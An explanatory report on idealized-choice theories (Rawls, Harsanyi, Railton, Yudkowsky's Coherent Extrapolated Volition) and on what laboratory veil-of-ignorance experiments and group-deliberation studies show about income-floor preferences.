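# Testing Idealized Choice with Real People: Veil-of-Ignorance Experiments and Deliberative Polls

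## What are the two idealized choices, and what could stand in for them?

An idealized choice is what people would choose or want under specified conditions that no actual person meets in full. Moral and political philosophers turn to such choices because people tend to favour rules that suit their own position, and often want things out of ignorance or haste. If a theorist can describe a situation without these problems and work out what people would choose there, that choice seems to deserve more respect than current opinion does.

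Two families of theory appeal to the choices people would make under idealized conditions. In one, people choose rules for their society without knowing which place in it will be theirs. The political philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both built theories of this kind but reached different conclusions. In the other, people choose after learning more and reflecting further than they have now. Philosophers have used that idea to define what is good for a person, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. Nobody can put a person fully into either situation, but researchers have put real people into rough versions of both. The question is how much we can learn about the idealized choices from what those people did.

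### Choosing without knowing one's place

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined free and equal people meeting to agree on principles of justice for their society, a situation he called the original position. The parties choose behind a veil of ignorance, which means they do not know which position in society will be theirs. Rawls's veil is thick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties do not know their class, race, gender, talents, religion or values, or even how rich their society is. They keep general knowledge of subjects such as economics and psychology.

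Since the parties do not know what they want out of life, they compare societies by primary goods rather than by how well each would satisfy their wishes. Primary goods are Rawls's term for things useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls gives the parties a list of conceptions of justice from the history of philosophy, including several kinds of utilitarianism. Without bargaining or drafting anything, they compare these in pairs until one remains that everyone accepts.

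Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose his two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and equal political rights. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if the inequalities most benefit the worst-off (the difference principle). Liberty has priority, so no gain in income can justify a loss of liberty, and the difference principle applies only once liberty and opportunity are secure.

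Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, pointed out that he had used much the same device in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls first published on it. In his version, a person compares two social systems on the assumption of an equal chance of being anyone in them. If there are *n* people, the chance of being each one is 1/*n*. Harsanyi also assumed that a rational person facing risk maximizes expected utility, where utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person who gets it. The expected utility of a system is then

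(1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*

and the right-hand side is simply average utility. So a purely self-interested person who might turn out to be anyone will favour whatever system has the highest average. The chooser has to imagine having the other people's tastes as well as their circumstances. To judge whether a diet of fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, Harsanyi noted, one must ask how much *they* like fish.

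The two rules give different results in a small example. Suppose a society has three positions with the same number of people in each. The figures are yearly incomes in thousands of dollars.

| | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 20 | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Society B | 6 | 30 | 54 | 30 |

A is better under the difference principle because its worst-off have 20 rather than 6. This would be true even if the best-off in B had ten times as much. B is better under the rule of maximizing the average.

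The experiments use income in place of utility, which can change which society Harsanyi's reasoning appears to favor. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. Moving from B to A raises the worst-off position's income from 6 to 20, or about 1.7 doublings, and lowers the other two incomes by a combined 1.3 doublings or so. Average utility is then higher in A even though average income is higher in B, so someone reasoning exactly as Harsanyi recommends would pick A, as Rawls would.

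Harsanyi thought the disagreement was about a decision rule. He took Rawls's parties to be following maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and he thought the rule absurd. A New Yorker who followed it would have to refuse an excellent job in Chicago and keep a dull one at home, because the plane might crash, however small the chance. He also thought people could not avoid using probabilities by declining to state them. If someone can choose freely between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses, the choice shows which result the person treats as having at least an even chance. By the same reasoning, someone who follows maximin in the original position acts as though they were nearly certain to end up worst-off.

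Rawls defended maximin only for choices that meet three conditions: the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, the guaranteed minimum is good enough that gains above it matter little, and the alternatives carry outcomes nobody could accept. He later gave the point about probabilities a minor role and relied mainly on the fact that the parties choose once, can never reopen the matter, and stake everything on it, including the freedom to live by their convictions. This is a strong argument for the liberties but a much weaker one for the difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that maximin is no longer rational, even in the original position, when the alternative is average utility with liberties, opportunities and a social minimum already guaranteed. Rawls needed further arguments for the difference principle, about reciprocity, self-respect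 and what people could willingly live with. An experiment in which people divide only income therefore bears on the part of his theory that depends least on maximin.

Commentators disagree about what divides Rawls and Harsanyi. Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, hold that the two men saw the original position in the same way but treated uncertainty differently. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the split to different moral ideals. On his account, Rawls left probabilities out to model autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality. Moehler's reading seems more convincing, and it is supported by a footnote in which Harsanyi wrote that the equal chances may be read as a purely moral principle that gives everyone's interests the same weight from the start. If so, an experimenter who tells participants that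 every position is equally likely is building in Harsanyi's moral assumption, and the experiment is not a neutral test between the two theories.

### Choosing with more knowledge and reflection

A person behind the veil lacks the knowledge needed to be partial but may still be wrong about many things. Full-information accounts address such errors. They usually concern what is good for a single person, and they start from the idea that people often want things they would not want if they understood them better. In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers the information relevant to a desire. The desire counts as rational if the person still has it afterward.

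In his 1986 paper *Moral Realism*, Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of his own constitution, circumstances and history, unlimited powers of imagination, and flawless reasoning about means and ends. He calls the result A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's situation. He asks this rather than what A+ wants for himself because the two can differ a good deal. For example, A+ has no use for more information, but A may need it badly.

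His illustration is a traveller named Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make things worse. The fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, and so clear fluids are what is good for him, even though he finds the idea distasteful. (Rawls belongs in this family as well. He defined a person's good as the plan of life that person would choose with full knowledge of the circumstances, so the two kinds of idealized choice are not the property of two rival camps.)

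Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea from one person to all of humanity. He asked what goal a superintelligent AI should have, if someone could build one that reliably pursued the goal it was given. His first example is close to Lonnie's milk. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but fails to help him. The extrapolated volition of a person or of humanity is what they would want if they knew more and had reflected further. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on humanity's extrapolated volition.

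Yudkowsky set out the proposal as a list of conditions, and the earlier ones describe improved people. They know more, as Fred does once he learns where the diamond is. They think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better, so they find the simple plan that would otherwise have taken them another week. They are more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, then killing Steve is not part of his volition. They have also grown up farther together, because people form their views in company, and a forecast of what each would think alone would miss that.

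Under the remaining conditions, the AI acts only where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes cohere. It leaves options open where humanity's course depends on decisions people have yet to make. Yudkowsky considered how strong and settled a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a slight, confused one held by 60 percent. He also thought that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. People's own wishes determine which of their desires count and how the procedure itself may change.

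Yudkowsky also graded extrapolations by what he called distance. At short distance, the actual person would readily agree once someone explained the result. At medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, the person would find the result incomprehensible. He thought only short-distance extrapolation was acceptable between people, because they are bad at predicting one another's better judgment and too fond of overriding it.

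### Three claims, and what an experiment could reach

Someone who puts forward a theory of this kind may be claiming any of three things:

1. Under the stated conditions, a person would choose a particular principle or outcome.
2. Different people under those conditions would agree on it.
3. Because they would choose it, it is just, or good, or the right thing to act on.

The theories depend on these claims to different degrees. Railton's account doesn't require agreement, since it concerns one person at a time. Yudkowsky's does, but he treats whether people would agree as an open question, and he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if humanity's volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate. In Rawls's account, agreement is nearly automatic because the parties have the same information and interests, and critics have objected that a single chooser would do just as well.

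Frohlich and Oppenheimer, who ran veil-of-ignorance experiments, set out the argument as a syllogism in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Any principle that people would accept unanimously under ideal conditions of impartiality is a valid principle of justice; people would accept principle P unanimously under those conditions; so P is valid. They held that the second premise is a question of fact, and that philosophers had been trying to settle it by reasoning alone. Their best evidence is that Rawls and Harsanyi reached different answers from very similar premises. They also quote the philosopher R. M. Hare's complaint that the parties in the original position are copies of Rawls with the altruism taken out.

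Rawls called the parties artificial persons, and he was arguing about what it would be rational for them to choose. A defender can always answer that real participants who chose something else reasoned badly or were not relevantly like the parties. Harsanyi's result is a short piece of algebra that no experiment will overturn, but whether people treat uncertainty as he assumed remains open. An experiment therefore bears on the first claim insofar as the theorist is predicting what human beings would do. The second claim is easier to test because researchers can observe whether people with different backgrounds settle on the same principle when placed in the same situation, though agreement in a rough version of the situation might not carry over to the ideal one.

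The third claim is a moral one, and data cannot establish it. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. Rawls answered that the original position creates no obligations and only helps people see what their convictions about fairness commit them to. Whichever of them is right, the step from "people would choose it" to "it is just" needs a premise that no laboratory choice can supply, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer assume that premise at the outset. Experiments can still bear on the argument indirectly. Rawls required his parties to choose only principles they could willingly honour after the veil lifts, and experiments can test whether people go on accepting a principle once they know their place.

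### Two proxies

In this report, a proxy is a real procedure that approximates some of the conditions of an idealized choice, so that researchers can take its result as evidence about that choice. Frohlich and Oppenheimer defend the use of proxies by comparison with physics. A theory of motion may describe bodies in a perfect vacuum, which nobody can produce, so physicists test it in imperfect ones and expect its predictions to become more accurate as conditions approach the ideal. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded only that a principle that groups accept unanimously in the laboratory "has a claim" to validity, and that one that attracts hardly any support is presumably a bad candidate. But the comparison with physics requires more than one experiment under one set of conditions, which cannot show whether the results converge as the conditions improve.

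The first proxy is the laboratory veil of ignorance, in which a small group chooses a rule for dividing income before any member learns his or her own share. The experiment deals with only one primary good, income, and hides only the participants' places in the distribution. They still know their values, their politics and the country they live in. The second proxy is the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample before and after its members read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. The opinions they report afterwards are considered opinions. Participants gain information and time to reflect, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would call short distance, and they know who they are throughout.

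Railton foresaw that any such procedure could change the interests it is meant to measure, because giving people the knowledge and capacities his account calls for may disturb their psychology. He noted that ordinary surveys have the same problem, since reflecting on a preference can alter it, and he took this as a reason for caution rather than scepticism. The caution also applies to laboratory experiments, where the experimenter has to teach participants the principles of justice before they can choose among them.

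## What did groups choose behind a laboratory veil of ignorance?

Most groups chose to guarantee everyone a minimum income and then make the average as high as possible. Only one group chose Rawls's difference principle, and about one in eight chose to maximize the average with no conditions. Frohlich and Oppenheimer began this work with Cheryl Eavey in the 1980s. By 1992 they had results from 98 sessions with university students in Maryland, Florida, Manitoba and Warsaw.

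In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) treated two of Rawls's claims as predictions. The first was that people in something like the original position would agree unanimously on a principle of justice. The second was that they would agree on the difference principle. The researchers doubted the second claim because they thought that people who care about fairness weigh several values at once, including how much a rule gives the worst-off and how much it costs everybody else. The difference principle ranks distributions by their lowest income alone.

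### How a session ran

Five students who did not know one another well sat at separate desks and read a booklet. It described four rules for dividing income: maximizing the floor, maximizing the average, maximizing the average with a floor constraint, and maximizing the average with a range constraint. Participants who wanted either constraint had to specify its dollar amount.

The descriptions were only a few sentences long, and one was arguably unfair. Participants read that maximizing the floor meant no one's income could rise unless the poorest people gained too, which makes the rule sound as if it holds everyone else back. In the tables they used later, applying the rule meant choosing the distribution with the highest minimum income, however much the rich had.

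Participants ranked the four rules, worked through an example and took a short test on which distribution each rule selects. Anyone who failed had to review the material and retake the test until they passed.

Each participant then made four choices alone, for money. For each choice, the participant saw a table of four income distributions, each divided into five income classes. The participant picked a rule, which selected one of the distributions, and then drew a slip of paper from a bag to find out his or her income class. Participants received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also listed what the same class would have earned under the other rules, so someone who drew the lowest class could see what he or she would have earned with an income floor.

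The five then had to choose a rule together. They knew that the experimenters had a large set of payoff distributions, that the stakes were much higher than before, and that chance would decide who got which income. They did not know how many distributions there were or what figures they contained. They could propose their own rules, but a rule could not name a person. It also could not require strict equality, because the set might contain no equal distribution, though a group could ask for the smallest possible range of incomes.

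The discussion had to last at least five minutes and usually took about twenty-five. It ended only when all five members agreed, in a secret ballot, that they had nothing more to discuss. They then voted on the rules two at a time, again in secret, and a rule won only if all five preferred it to every alternative.

If the group agreed on a rule, the experimenters drew a distribution at random from those that fitted it, and otherwise they drew one from the whole set. They then assigned the five incomes at random. A group that failed to agree lost only its say over what kind of distribution it would get, so its members had only a weak incentive to compromise. At the end of the session, participants completed a questionnaire about their backgrounds and political attitudes.

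### The sample problem

The booklet's example shows what the four rules do. The figures are yearly household incomes. The floor of each distribution is the income of its low class, and the range is the gap between its highest and lowest incomes.

| Income class | Share of population | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
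| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| **Average** | | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |
| **Range** | | $20,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 | $6,000 |

The averages weight each income by the share of people who receive it. For distribution 1 the sum is

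0.05 × 32,000 + 0.10 × 27,000 + 0.50 × 24,000 + 0.25 × 13,000 + 0.10 × 12,000 = 20,750.

Each class's share is also a participant's chance of being placed in it, so someone who chose distribution 1 could expect this income on average.

Maximizing the average selects distribution 1, and maximizing the floor selects distribution 4. What the other two rules select depends on the figure that goes with them:

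| Rule | Figure | Distribution selected |
|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | $12,000 | 1 |
| Floor constraint | $13,000 or $14,000 | 3 |
| Floor constraint | $15,000 | 4 |
| Range constraint | $20,000 | 1 |
| Range constraint | $17,000 | 3 |
| Range constraint | $15,000 | 2 |
| Range constraint | $6,000 | 4 |

With a floor of $12,000, all four distributions qualify, and distribution 1 wins because it has the highest average. A floor of $13,000 rules out distribution 1, and distribution 3 has the highest average of the remaining three. The worst-off then get $14,000, $2,000 more than under distribution 1, and the average falls by $900.

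The floor constraint is a family of rules that differ in where they set the floor. If the floor is low enough, the rule selects the same distribution as maximizing the average, and if it is high enough, the rule selects the same one as the difference principle. A group's vote for a floor constraint therefore shows little about whether the group is closer to Harsanyi or Rawls until it names a number. In the experiments, groups had to name that number without seeing the distributions. If a group asked for a higher floor than any distribution offered, the experimenters gave it the distribution with the highest floor available, which is the one the difference principle selects.

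The sums at stake in these individual choices were tiny. In the example, choosing distribution 4 over distribution 1 lowered the expected payoff by about 27 cents, from about $2.07 to about $1.80, and raised the worst possible payoff by 30 cents, from $1.20 to $1.50.

The four tables that participants used for their paid choices also made the drawbacks of each simple rule obvious. In one table, the difference principle, which maximizes the floor, raised the lowest income from $12,500 to $13,000 but cut the average from $19,200 to $14,800. In another, it selected the distribution with the widest gap, with $100,000 for the best-off and $13,000 for the worst-off. Maximizing the average always selected the distribution with the lowest floor, and in one table this left the worst-off with $6,000 when they could have had $13,000. Frohlich and Oppenheimer built in these trade-offs deliberately, reasoning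 that redistribution reduces incentives and so lowers total income, but they list the decision among the possible flaws in their design. Working through the tables may well have led participants to look for a compromise in the discussion. The tables cannot fully explain the groups' choices, though, because in a later version with paid work, groups skipped this exercise and 15 out of 18 still adopted some kind of floor constraint.

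### Agreement, and what groups agreed on

Of the 98 sessions, the experimenters imposed a rule in ten and let a majority decide in five. The other 83 groups had to agree unanimously, and 76 did. All seven failures happened in Poland, where researchers repeated the experiment with Warsaw students but mistakenly departed from the procedure. They called for a vote after five minutes and, if it failed, ended the discussion and paid the group. In North America, a group that reached an impasse could go back to talking.

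Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe the 76 as all the cases in which groups had no time limit, but the figure includes at least twelve Polish groups that agreed under a time limit. All of the groups with unlimited time, a little over sixty, reached agreement, while more than a third of the Polish groups did not. Extra time probably explains much of the difference, but the country and the procedure changed together, so the data are not enough to confirm this.

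All sixty-odd groups reached agreement, which is still remarkable given how little they stood to lose. But the groups had only five members each, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer think larger groups might find unanimity much harder. The procedure also put some pressure on dissenters, since a lone holdout could keep four other people in the room. Despite the unanimous agreements, at least one member of most groups privately ranked a different principle first.

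Counting the five majority-rule groups, 81 groups chose a principle. Their choices were:

- a floor constraint in 63 groups (78 percent)
- maximizing the average in 10 groups (12 percent)
- a range constraint in 7 groups (9 percent)
- maximizing the floor in 1 group (1 percent)

Frohlich and colleagues point out that the winning principle is what Rawls called intuitionistic, meaning that it balances several values without a fixed formula for weighing them. Rawls considered and rejected such principles. He worried, among other things, that the parties would have no basis for agreeing on where to set the minimum.

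The list of options may have made groups more likely to choose a floor constraint. The booklet offered only one other compromise, a range constraint, which limited how far the richest could pull ahead. Groups could invent their own rules, but only a few did, mostly by combining a floor with a range. Members who want to protect the poor and members who want to leave high earners alone can also both vote for a floor and then bargain over its level. By Frohlich and Oppenheimer's account, this bargaining took up a substantial part of the discussions.

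### How high a floor

Two of the 63 groups defined their floor by a formula based on the average income. The other 61 named figures ranging from $2,000 to $24,000, with a mean of $12,169 and a median of $12,000. About half the groups chose floors between $10,000 and $13,000.

| Location | Groups | Mean floor | Median floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
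| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Poland | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

The three North American averages are close together and a little above the roughly $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer took as the poverty level. Participants may have shared an idea of what a household needs. They may also have been influenced by the printed materials, since 20 of the 61 groups named exactly $10,000 or exactly $12,000, the two floor constraints on the sample income slip that the book reproduces. The match could be a coincidence because round numbers are popular anyway, and nobody varied the printed figures to find out.

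Polish groups set floors almost twice as high as North American groups did, and higher relative to what counted as hardship in Poland, but they chose much the same principles. In the standard version of the experiment, nine Polish groups chose a floor constraint, two a range constraint and one the maximum average, while all 14 comparable North American groups chose a floor constraint. This comparison leaves out the single group that maximized the floor. At the time, Poland had a communist government, Manitoba had a socialist one and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States. Frohlich and Oppenheimer take the similar results as a sign that the preference for a floor does not depend on political culture. This evidence is weaker because all the participants were university students, and students in Warsaw and Winnipeg may have been more alike than their governments were.

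The height of the floor depended on participants' politics. The final questionnaire asked how much they agreed with four statements, including that relative equality of wealth is a good thing and that government should ensure a decent standard of living for the poor. The researchers added up the answers to give each participant a score from 4 to 20. The average was 15.3 in Poland and 13.3 in North America. A group's average score accounted for about 44 percent of the variation in the floors, and score and location together accounted for 57 percent. None of the social or economic characteristics the researchers measured made a significant difference.

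Frohlich and Oppenheimer do not think this undermines their result. In their view, impartial reasoning produced the principle, and bargaining among people with different values produced the number. They add that a fair floor has to depend on what a society can afford, since nobody in a medieval village would have proposed $10,000 a year. That is a good explanation of why floors should differ between rich and poor societies, but it does not explain why they also varied with how much a group's members liked redistribution, even among North American students alone. This influence of participants' existing politics matters because, as the sample problem shows, the number can decide whether a floor constraint amounts to Harsanyi's rule or to Rawls's. The evidence on Rawls's worry about the number is mixed, since members of the same group nearly always agreed on a figure, but different groups agreed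 on very different ones.

### Changing the details

An experiment like this might owe its result to some accident of wording or money, so Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran several variants.

One variant raised the apparent stakes by using lower floors and higher top incomes in the tables for the individual choices. The researchers expected the worse outcome for the bottom class to draw people toward maximizing the floor. A second variant presented the payoffs as losses. Before the group discussion, the experimenters credited each participant with $40 and explained that the group's rule would determine how much of it each person lost. Participants could take home the same amounts as before, but psychologists had found that people react more strongly to losses than to gains, so the researchers again expected more attention to the worst outcome. They also tested the two changes together.

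Another variant addressed the suspicion that participants were trying to please experimenters who kept talking about justice. The booklet for these groups described a study of how committees distribute money. It replaced "principles" with "rules" and did not mention justice or fairness. In the final variant, participants worked for their incomes.

| Version | Floor constraint | Maximum average | Range constraint | Maximum floor | No agreement | Groups |
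|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 34 |
| Losses | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Higher stakes | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Higher stakes and losses | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| No mention of justice | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Paid work | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| **All** | 63 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 88 |

The floor constraint won a majority in every version of the experiment, which is the best evidence that no single feature of the design produced this result. No group that faced losses or higher stakes chose the difference principle, which maximizes the floor.

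If anything, groups chose Harsanyi's rule more often in the variants. Among the 27 standard groups that reached agreement, one maximized the average. Among the 36 groups in the four altered versions without paid work, nine did. Six of those nine were groups facing losses, which is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The numbers are small and the versions did not all run in the same places, so the difference could be chance. But the standard version's talk of justice and its framing in terms of gains could also have led more groups to choose the floor constraint than otherwise would have. Two of the six groups that heard nothing about justice maximized the average. A larger test of that version would have been very useful, because Harsanyi's chooser is supposed to be purely self-interested and six groups are too few to show how such a chooser would behave.

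Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tested whether the variants changed the height of the floor, comparing versions within the same location where they could. None of the differences was statistically significant, but each comparison had only three to seven groups on each side, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. In Maryland, for example, four standard groups set an average floor of $12,125, while six higher-stakes groups set an average of $9,770, almost a fifth lower. That is hardly evidence that the stakes made no difference, and this difference too was in the direction the researchers had not expected.

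The stakes were small even in the "higher stakes" sessions, where people chose how to divide amounts of up to about $40 for an hour or two of their time. No laboratory budget comes close to what Rawls's parties have at stake.

### The reasons participants gave

Frohlich and Oppenheimer recorded the discussions and quote from them at length. Nearly every group wanted some kind of income floor. Some participants did not want anyone to go without food or shelter. Others argued that very poor people cannot get the nutrition or education they need to escape poverty, so a floor gives them a chance. One pointed out that a society without a floor would have more crime, which would cost everybody money through insurance and health care.

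Participants argued against a high floor mainly because they worried that people would not bother to get a degree, or to work at all, if they could live comfortably without doing so. Several groups tried to separate people who could not support themselves from people who would not, and disliked the idea of paying for those who would not. Participants also appealed to what people deserve. In one exchange, a participant who wanted to be rich added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Another replied that justice means earning more if you study and contribute more, and that welfare is not justice. The two ended up arguing over whether society should support 10 percent of its members or 2 percent.

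Range constraints had little support. Participants saw them as a pointless limit on the chance of making a lot of money, and one said openly that the motive for opposing them was selfish. Most groups chose a floor constraint because it seemed to protect people with the lowest incomes without ruling out high ones.

In one group that chose differently, a participant declined to think about his or her own prospects and preferred to look down on society "as if I'm some kind of god". From that view, maximizing the average seemed best. The same participant admitted that someone who might land in any position would do better to choose a range constraint, which would secure a reasonable income. Another member gave in, but remarked, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom." The first participant reached different rules from the god's-eye view and from the gamble over one's own position,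 although in Harsanyi's theory the two are supposed to lead to the same rule.

Another group, in the version with paid work, chose a range constraint of zero, so everyone would get the same amount. Its members reasoned that none of them had been able to prepare for the task, that they were all spending the same amount of time on it, and that five people can trust one another in a way that fifty million cannot. They said they would never choose such a rule for a whole society. Other groups thought of themselves as legislating for a country, and many discussions moved between choosing for the group and choosing for a society. One participant tried to reconcile the two by saying, "What's best for society, we'd better figure, is best for us."

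Participants also sometimes reasoned from what they knew about themselves. One expected to earn a great deal after the age of fifty and did not want to plan around an average income. The random draw made this expectation irrelevant to the payoff, but a person thinking about the real society outside the laboratory still knows his or her likely place in it.

Participants who opposed a high floor because it would weaken incentives were also drawing on what they believed about real economies. In 70 of the 88 groups that made a decision, or tried to, nobody worked for the incomes. The experimenters had fixed the distributions in advance, so a high floor could not have made anyone work less or reduced the total. One participant began by thinking it would be nice to make the lowest income as high as possible, but then asked why anyone would work hard only to hand over the money, and dropped the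 idea. Rawls had an answer to this, since the difference principle allows higher pay for people who would otherwise work less, as long as the worst-off gain from it, but the booklet did not explain that to participants.

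## Did the experiment produce the choice, or did participants bring it with them?

Participants largely brought the choice with them. More than half ranked the floor constraint first as soon as they had read about the four rules, before discussing them or making a choice for money. Discussion then persuaded some of the others and turned a majority view into unanimous agreement.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer saw that their argument could fail if the sessions only recorded opinions that participants already held. The sessions would then amount to a survey of attitudes, which is no basis for a theory of justice. So they had participants rank the rules several times during each session and looked for changes.

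### How the rankings moved

The table shows the percentage of participants who ranked each rule first. The first two columns cover 414 people and the last covers 409.

| Rule ranked first | On first reading | Just before discussion | After the group's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 57% | 57% | 70% |
| Maximum average | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| Range constraint | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| Maximum floor | 10% | 7% | 4% |

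Between the first two rankings, participants studied the rules on their own, took the test and made their four paid choices. Support for the floor constraint rose from 237 to 238, while support for maximizing the average rose from 83 to 106. The paid choices may explain the difference. Each was a small gamble over income classes, and when only a dollar or two is at stake, the sensible bet is the distribution with the highest average. This part of the session also most resembled the situation of Harsanyi's single chooser, and it moved people towards his rule before the discussion moved them back.

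These figures show the net change in a group's totals, which leaves out switches that cancelled each other out. Gross change, which counts everyone who switched, was much larger. During individual study 119 people (29 percent) changed their first choice, and 93 (23 percent) did so during the discussion. Frohlich and Oppenheimer take these changes as evidence that the sessions did more than record fixed beliefs.

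The floor constraint lost the smallest share of its supporters during the discussion, 6 percent, compared with 38 percent for maximizing the average and more than half for each of the other two rules. The share of participants who were sure or very sure of their ranking rose from about 65 percent at the first ranking to 85 percent after the group's decision.

After the discussion, people had on balance left all three other rules for the one that was already ahead. Maximizing the floor, which does the most for the worst-off, lost 17 of its 29 supporters and gained only five, so the discussion did not simply make people more generous to the poor.

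### From a majority to unanimity

Of the 76 groups that reached unanimous agreement, only five began with all their members ranking the same rule first, about as many as chance would produce. If 57 percent of people favour a rule, the probability that five people picked at random all favour it is 0.57⁵, or about 6 percent, which comes to between four and five of the 76 groups.

Every member privately ranked the group's choice first in only 20 of the 76 groups (26 percent). A rule needed a unanimous vote to win, so the dissenters in the other 56 groups must have voted against their own favourite, unless they changed their minds between the ballot and the questionnaire. A unanimous vote in the laboratory is therefore weaker evidence of a shared judgment than it appears. Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that the decision was usually a compromise for at least one member, and they argue that Rawls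 also had a workable political consensus in mind. But in Rawls's account, no party has to give way to the others.

If groups of five had formed at random from these participants, and each had adopted the rule that the largest number of its members ranked first just before the discussion, with ties split evenly, about three-quarters of the groups would have chosen a floor constraint, by a rough calculation. In the actual experiments, 78 percent did. Participants' opinions before the discussion are therefore nearly enough to explain how often groups chose a floor constraint, but they don't explain how all five members came to accept it.

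The actual groups also tended to follow their members' earlier opinions. Frohlich and Oppenheimer scored each person's ranking of the rules from 30 points for first place to zero for last. Just before the discussion, members of groups that later chose to maximize the average gave that rule about 22 points, compared with 16 in groups that later chose a floor constraint.

Even so, participants may not have arrived with settled views on income floors. Nobody asked what they thought before they read the booklet. They gave their first ranking afterward, and some may have been reacting to the booklet's unflattering description of maximizing the floor.

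### What the discussion added

In ten of the paid-work sessions, the experimenters imposed a floor constraint of $9,900 without any discussion or vote. Participants ranked the rules before and after the experimenters announced this. The floor constraint received 25 of 50 first-place rankings before the announcement and 25 after it. This is good evidence that participants were not just trying to please the experimenters, since hearing which rule the experimenters had picked did not make it more popular.

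Even without discussion and choice, ten of the 50 participants switched their first choice, a rate of 20 percent compared with 23 percent during the discussions. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's conclusion that people do not change their preferences under those conditions is therefore not quite right. The switches did differ in direction. After the announcement, four people switched to the floor constraint and four abandoned it, but in the discussions 65 switched to it and only 14 abandoned it. It seems that about a fifth of participants would change their first choice from one questionnaire to the next whatever happened in between. The total number of switches is therefore poor evidence that the experiment affected anyone, and the case for an effect rests on the net shift toward the floor constraint during discussion.

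The comparison doesn't show what caused this shift. Groups that had a choice heard arguments, felt some pressure to agree and then voted, and any of these could have raised the floor constraint's ranking. For example, people may like a rule more because they have just voted for it.

Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) separate some of these influences in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*. They put 240 people, mostly students in Lyon, into groups of five and told them their positions at the start, so there was no veil of ignorance. Each person ranked seven ways of dividing a sum of money. The most equal division gave everyone €11. The most unequal gave the richest member €26.50 and the poorest €1.50, but raised the total from €55 to €60. The middle member received €11 under every division, and so had no financial stake in the outcome.

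After the first ranking, 175 participants discussed the divisions with their group in a ten-minute written chat. They then ranked the divisions again in private, and once more after joining a new group they had no contact with. The share who put the equal division first rose from 46 to 65 percent after the chat and fell to 55 percent in the new groups. The other 65 participants learned how their group's members had chosen and spent ten minutes writing an essay on the reasons for and against the divisions. Their rankings changed much less.

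The reasons for the shift seem to have depended on a person's position. Ferreira and colleagues scored each ranking from 0 (always preferring the more unequal division) to 1 (always preferring the more equal one). The two richer members of each group averaged 0.08 before the chat, 0.39 after it, and 0.16 in new groups of strangers. The researchers conclude that most of the richer members' new generosity came from a bond with the people they had been talking to. Middle members averaged 0.69 before the chat, 0.87 after it, and 0.85 in their new groups, so their change of view was more lasting.

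Ferreira and colleagues credit this lasting change partly to persuasion and partly to people comparing themselves with others. The raw averages suggest that persuasion explains little of it. The average for middle members who wrote essays rose from 0.56 to 0.74, about as much as for those who chatted, although only 13 people were in that position.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants re-ranked the rules right after their group's decision and never did so as members of a new group, so their data cannot show whether they had changed their minds or were being loyal to the group. The middle members are more like people behind a veil, because they had no self-interested reason to prefer one division to another, and their example suggests that some of the shift was probably genuine. But the Lyon participants shifted a lot while knowing exactly who they were, so a shift during discussion does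 not by itself show that people are reasoning impartially. In both experiments, the option with the most initial support also gained the most, as one would expect if people were partly following the majority.

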